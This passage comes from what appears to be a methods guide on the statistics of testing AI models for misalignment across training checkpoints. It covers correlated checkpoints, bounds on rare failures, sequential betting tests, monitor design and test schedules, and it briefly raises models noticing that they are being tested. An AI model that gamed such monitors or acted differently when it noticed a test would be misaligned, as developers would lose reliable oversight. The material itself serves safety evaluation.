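With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints, five checkpoints are equivalent to 25/11.125, or about 2.25, independent ones. If the correlation applies to both the checkpoint noise and the interaction, the standard error in the worked example rises from 0.95 to about 1.3 points. Twenty neighbouring checkpoints are equivalent to about seven independent ones.

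Testing every second checkpoint lowers the correlation between consecutive tested checkpoints to 0.25, so five checkpoints count as about 3.4 independent ones. But wider spacing makes it more likely that the period tested includes a real trend, so the developer should plot the scores in order before averaging them.

Sampling noise lowers the measured correlation. With the assumed figures and four samples per prompt, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.38. An estimate from 20 checkpoints is also uncertain by about ±0.4. Heineman and colleagues assume independence in their calculation, and they tested this on checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart. The assumption is riskier for fine-tuning runs with a checkpoint every few steps. A developer who can't estimate the correlation could report the error calculated with r = 0 and with r = 0.5.

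### Rare behaviour

If a model fails in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, seeing no failures in 3,000 trials puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1%. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, can't bring the bound below about 0.57% even if the model refuses every request.

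*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models respond when tools fail at random at set rates. At the three lowest rates, no failures occurred in any of 90 test conditions. Each condition had only 50 trials, and at a failure rate of 0.1%, 50 trials have a 95% chance of containing no failures. On a graph, the lack of failures would have looked as though the effect had vanished. Printing the number of events next to every rate prevents this misreading.

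The trials also have to be independent, and repeated answers to one prompt usually aren't. Broadwater found that a small group of prompts caused most failures. Several failed in all three samples, while most prompts never failed. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always produces a failure and the others never do. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, but a random set of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of the failing ones, however many times each prompt is repeated. Fifteen answers without a failure to each of 200 prompts therefore support an upper bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate for those prompts. For the larger set they came from, the safe upper bound is 3/200, or 1.5%.

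In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

Kaur proposes using tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. An attack that succeeds equally often on both kinds of model gives no evidence, however often it fails. The 90% and 10% rates are illustrative, and an evaluator would need known safe and unsafe models to measure the real ones. Still, the argument is a good reason to spend part of a budget for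 rare harms on skilled red teaming.

Comparing two rare rates takes more data than bounding one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each version needs about

7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers, where 7.8 is the square of the 2.8 used for minimum detectable drift. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 answers per version, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

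An evaluator who wants to know which prompts fail can choose prompts as the results come in. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests a method that returns to prompts whose results are still uncertain. On JailbreakBench, the method had tried only 26% of the prompts after collecting as many answers as there were prompts, and had tried them all after four times as many answers. Asking every prompt once before letting the method choose would avoid this gap. The evaluator should also average the results within each prompt before combining the prompts, since otherwise the heavily tested ones dominate the total.

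### Testing again and again

A developer who tests 20 checkpoints at the 5% level runs a high risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Comparing every checkpoint with the same baseline makes the tests less independent. This lowers the chance of getting at least one false alarm, but false alarms tend to come in groups, because a baseline measurement that is too high or too low by chance affects every comparison.

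The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to reach the 0.25% level, which requires 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping the same power takes about 1.9 times as many answers per test.

The correction requires the developer to know the number of tests in advance. A sequential test removes this requirement and lets the developer check the results after every answer. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes the method as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1, bets against the null hypothesis at each label, and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. As long as no bet is favourable when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter when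 the evaluator stops.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the misalignment rate is at most 4%, and the developer wants to detect 7%. For each answer, the developer multiplies the wealth by one of two numbers:

- 0.07/0.04 = 1.75 if the answer is misaligned
- 0.93/0.96 = 0.969 if it is not

If the true rate is exactly 4%, these multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. If it is 7%, the wealth takes a little over 300 answers on average to reach 20, about as many as a single fixed test would need. The developer has to draw each prompt at random, because a fixed order could put the hardest prompts together and make some bets favourable.

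This test can be slow to detect a rise in the rate late in a long training run. After 2,000 answers at the 4% rate, the wealth will typically have shrunk to about a ten-millionth. If the rate then rises to 7%, the wealth takes about another 2,000 answers to recover. The developer can avoid this by starting a new test at each training stage and dividing the 5% between the stages. With five stages, each alarm threshold becomes 100, which takes around 500 answers to reach at a rate of 7%.

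Repeated testing without correction can produce many false alarms. A common way to monitor an AI judge is to compare its recent scores with human labels and rerun a test at the 5% significance level after every new score. In the experiments in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Li's own monitor runs a separate betting test for each combination of topic and scoring criterion, with a Bonferroni correction across them. When a mild decline affected only one topic, the separate tests detected it, but a test that pooled all the topics never did.

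### How far apart to test

If a disposition changes for a while and then changes back, a test can miss the whole episode. When the episode is shorter than the gap between tests and could start at any time, the chance that a test falls inside it is

length of the episode / gap between tests

If tests are 1,000 steps apart, an episode lasting 200 steps has a 20% chance of being tested. But with a fixed budget, testing more often means using fewer answers per test. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps, and the misalignment rate is 12% for 500 of them and a known 4% otherwise. Suppose also that the developer has a budget of 4,000 answers for the run and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to 5%. This example ignores checkpoint noise.

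| Tests | Answers per test | Gap in steps | Chance of testing during the episode | Chance of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 400 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 200 | 500 | 100% | Just over 90% |
| 40 | 100 | 250 | 100% (two tests) | Just under 80% |

The best gap between tested checkpoints here equals the length of the episode. A real developer doesn't know that length, so they have to decide on the shortest episode they would regret missing.

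A developer who saves checkpoints more often than they test them can go back and find when a disposition changed. Suppose two tests 2,500 steps apart give different results, and a checkpoint was saved every 100 steps. The developer can test the middle checkpoint, then repeat with the half that contains the change, locating it to within 100 steps in about five further tests. This works for lasting changes, but it won't find a change that began and reversed between the two original tests, because their results would match.

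### Fixed intervals and triggers

Testing at fixed intervals is simple to plan and prevents the developer from choosing convenient moments to test. But it uses as much testing in periods when the model changes little as in periods when it changes a lot.

Spacing tests by compute suits capabilities that improve with scale. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. With fourfold steps, the last three-quarters of a run's training can fall between two tests. Compute is also a poor guide to propensities, because a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can change them, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

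Testing between training stages, for example before and after supervised fine-tuning, concentrates tests where dispositions are most likely to change. A safety framework published by METR (2025) sets trigger points throughout development and deployment, some for lighter tests and some for full ones. The EU's Code of Practice also uses trigger points and, according to the law firm Kennedys, requires developers to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months. Testing only between stages misses dispositions that appear and disappear within a stage, which is a particular concern in long reinforcement learning.

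A monitor that needs little compute, such as a small judge, a short set of prompts or a reading of the model's internal activations, can run almost continuously and trigger a full test when its result changes. Kaplan's internal readings changed with the share of harmful training data even where the answers given after reasoning did not, so they could have triggered a test with reasoning switched off.

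A monitor helps only if it responds to the change it is meant to detect. Li had a cheap judge score every answer and an expensive one score a sample. Rules that used the cheap judge's scores to decide when to use the expensive judge worked badly. One detected the decline but cost almost 90% as much as using the expensive judge throughout, and another never detected it because the cheap judge scored everything too highly. Li's rule always sent a small random share of answers to the expensive judge, and raised that share as evidence from the expensive judge accumulated. It detected the decline at about a quarter of the full cost, though more slowly. A developer should likewise run some full tests at fixed or random times, whatever the monitor shows.

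The developer should also fix the schedule and alarm rule before training starts, which is possible even if the tests will change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but a developer can decide when to test before it knows which evaluations it will use.

### Three schedules

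The numbers in these schedules are suggestions based on the assumed deviations above. A pilot test should replace them where possible.

| | Small open model | Frontier training run | Outside evaluator with three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Effect of a change in the training recipe | This run and the released checkpoint | The version received |
| Training runs | 4 with the change, 4 without | 1 | 1 |
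| Tests during training | Last 5 checkpoints of each run: 200 prompts, 2 samples | 20 light tests: 200 prompts, 2 samples. At each of 3 stage changes, 5 checkpoints: 200 prompts, 4 samples | None |
| Tests of the final version | Included above | 200 prompts, 20 samples, plus 3,000 new prompts once each | 2,000 prompts, 2 samples, plus 100 anchor prompts, 4 samples on each of two versions |
| Total answers | 16,000 | 27,000 | 4,800 |

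For the small open model, most of the effort goes into repeating the training. If runs vary by 3.4 points, four runs per recipe can reliably detect only a difference of at least 8 to 9 points between recipes, and sampling more answers would barely help. Detecting a 4-point difference requires training more runs or finding a way to make them less variable. If the claim covers only post-training, all eight runs can start from one base model.

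The frontier developer can't repeat the training run, so it can't use this schedule to draw conclusions about the training recipe. A light test has a standard error of about 2.4 points, including checkpoint noise. If a result differs from a well-measured baseline by at least two standard errors, or 4.7 points, the developer runs a second test with new answers. The second test covers the same checkpoint and two on either side, since retesting the same weights alone would reproduce their checkpoint noise. About one of the 20 light tests will trigger a second test by chance. The developer uses the second tests to decide whether to report drift, and corrects for multiple comparisons based on the largest number of second tests that could occur.

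Comparing two stages with five checkpoints each can reliably detect a change of 3.8 points if the checkpoints are independent, or 5.2 points if neighbouring checkpoints correlate at 0.5. The 3,000 new prompts are a held-out test for rare failures in the release candidate, and they must all differ from one another.

The outside evaluator does nearly all its testing on the version provided. On the first day, it looks for faults by running a small set of prompts twice, checking that the tools work, and reading enough answers to see whether the model refuses the tasks or mentions being tested. It runs the main test on the second day. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.6 points, but writing that many good agent scenarios may be impossible. With 200 scenarios and 20 samples each, the standard error is 1.4 points.

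The evaluator uses the third day to rerun surprising results and test any new version the developer sends. With 100 anchor prompts, the evaluator can reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more between the two versions, and should report that limit if no difference appears. A longer anchor set would make smaller changes detectable. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change takes 50 to 140 questions, each in six paraphrases, for models whose answers vary as much as those of the two in that study.

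### Reporting checklist

A reader needs the following to judge how stable a reported score is:

- The exact checkpoint, the developer's reason for choosing it, and the number of others it competed with.
- Whether the claim concerns that checkpoint, the training run or the recipe, and how many runs support it.
- The number of distinct prompts, where they came from, which are paraphrases of one another, and whether anyone used them during training.
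- The samples per prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and token limit.
- The system prompt, tools, agent software and safeguards, with version identifiers, server details and test dates. Kishore also recommends archiving the raw answers.
- The judge's version, settings and full instructions, with its error rates against human labels. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the judge's instructions moved one model's harmful-response rate from 13.3% to 37.5%.
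- Failures and trials as counts, along with the number of unreadable, unfinished and refused answers.
- The standard error and the sources of variation it includes. If it covers only sampling noise, the report should say so.
- Every test the evaluator ran, including abandoned ones, together with the alarm rule, the correction for repeated tests and the date of both decisions.
- The longest stretch of training without a test.
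- How often the model mentioned being tested, and whether the rate differed on realistic versions of the same tasks.
- Which figures in the error calculation the evaluator measured, borrowed from other models or assumed. Verma links each published number to a file recording the run behind it, which lets a reader check.
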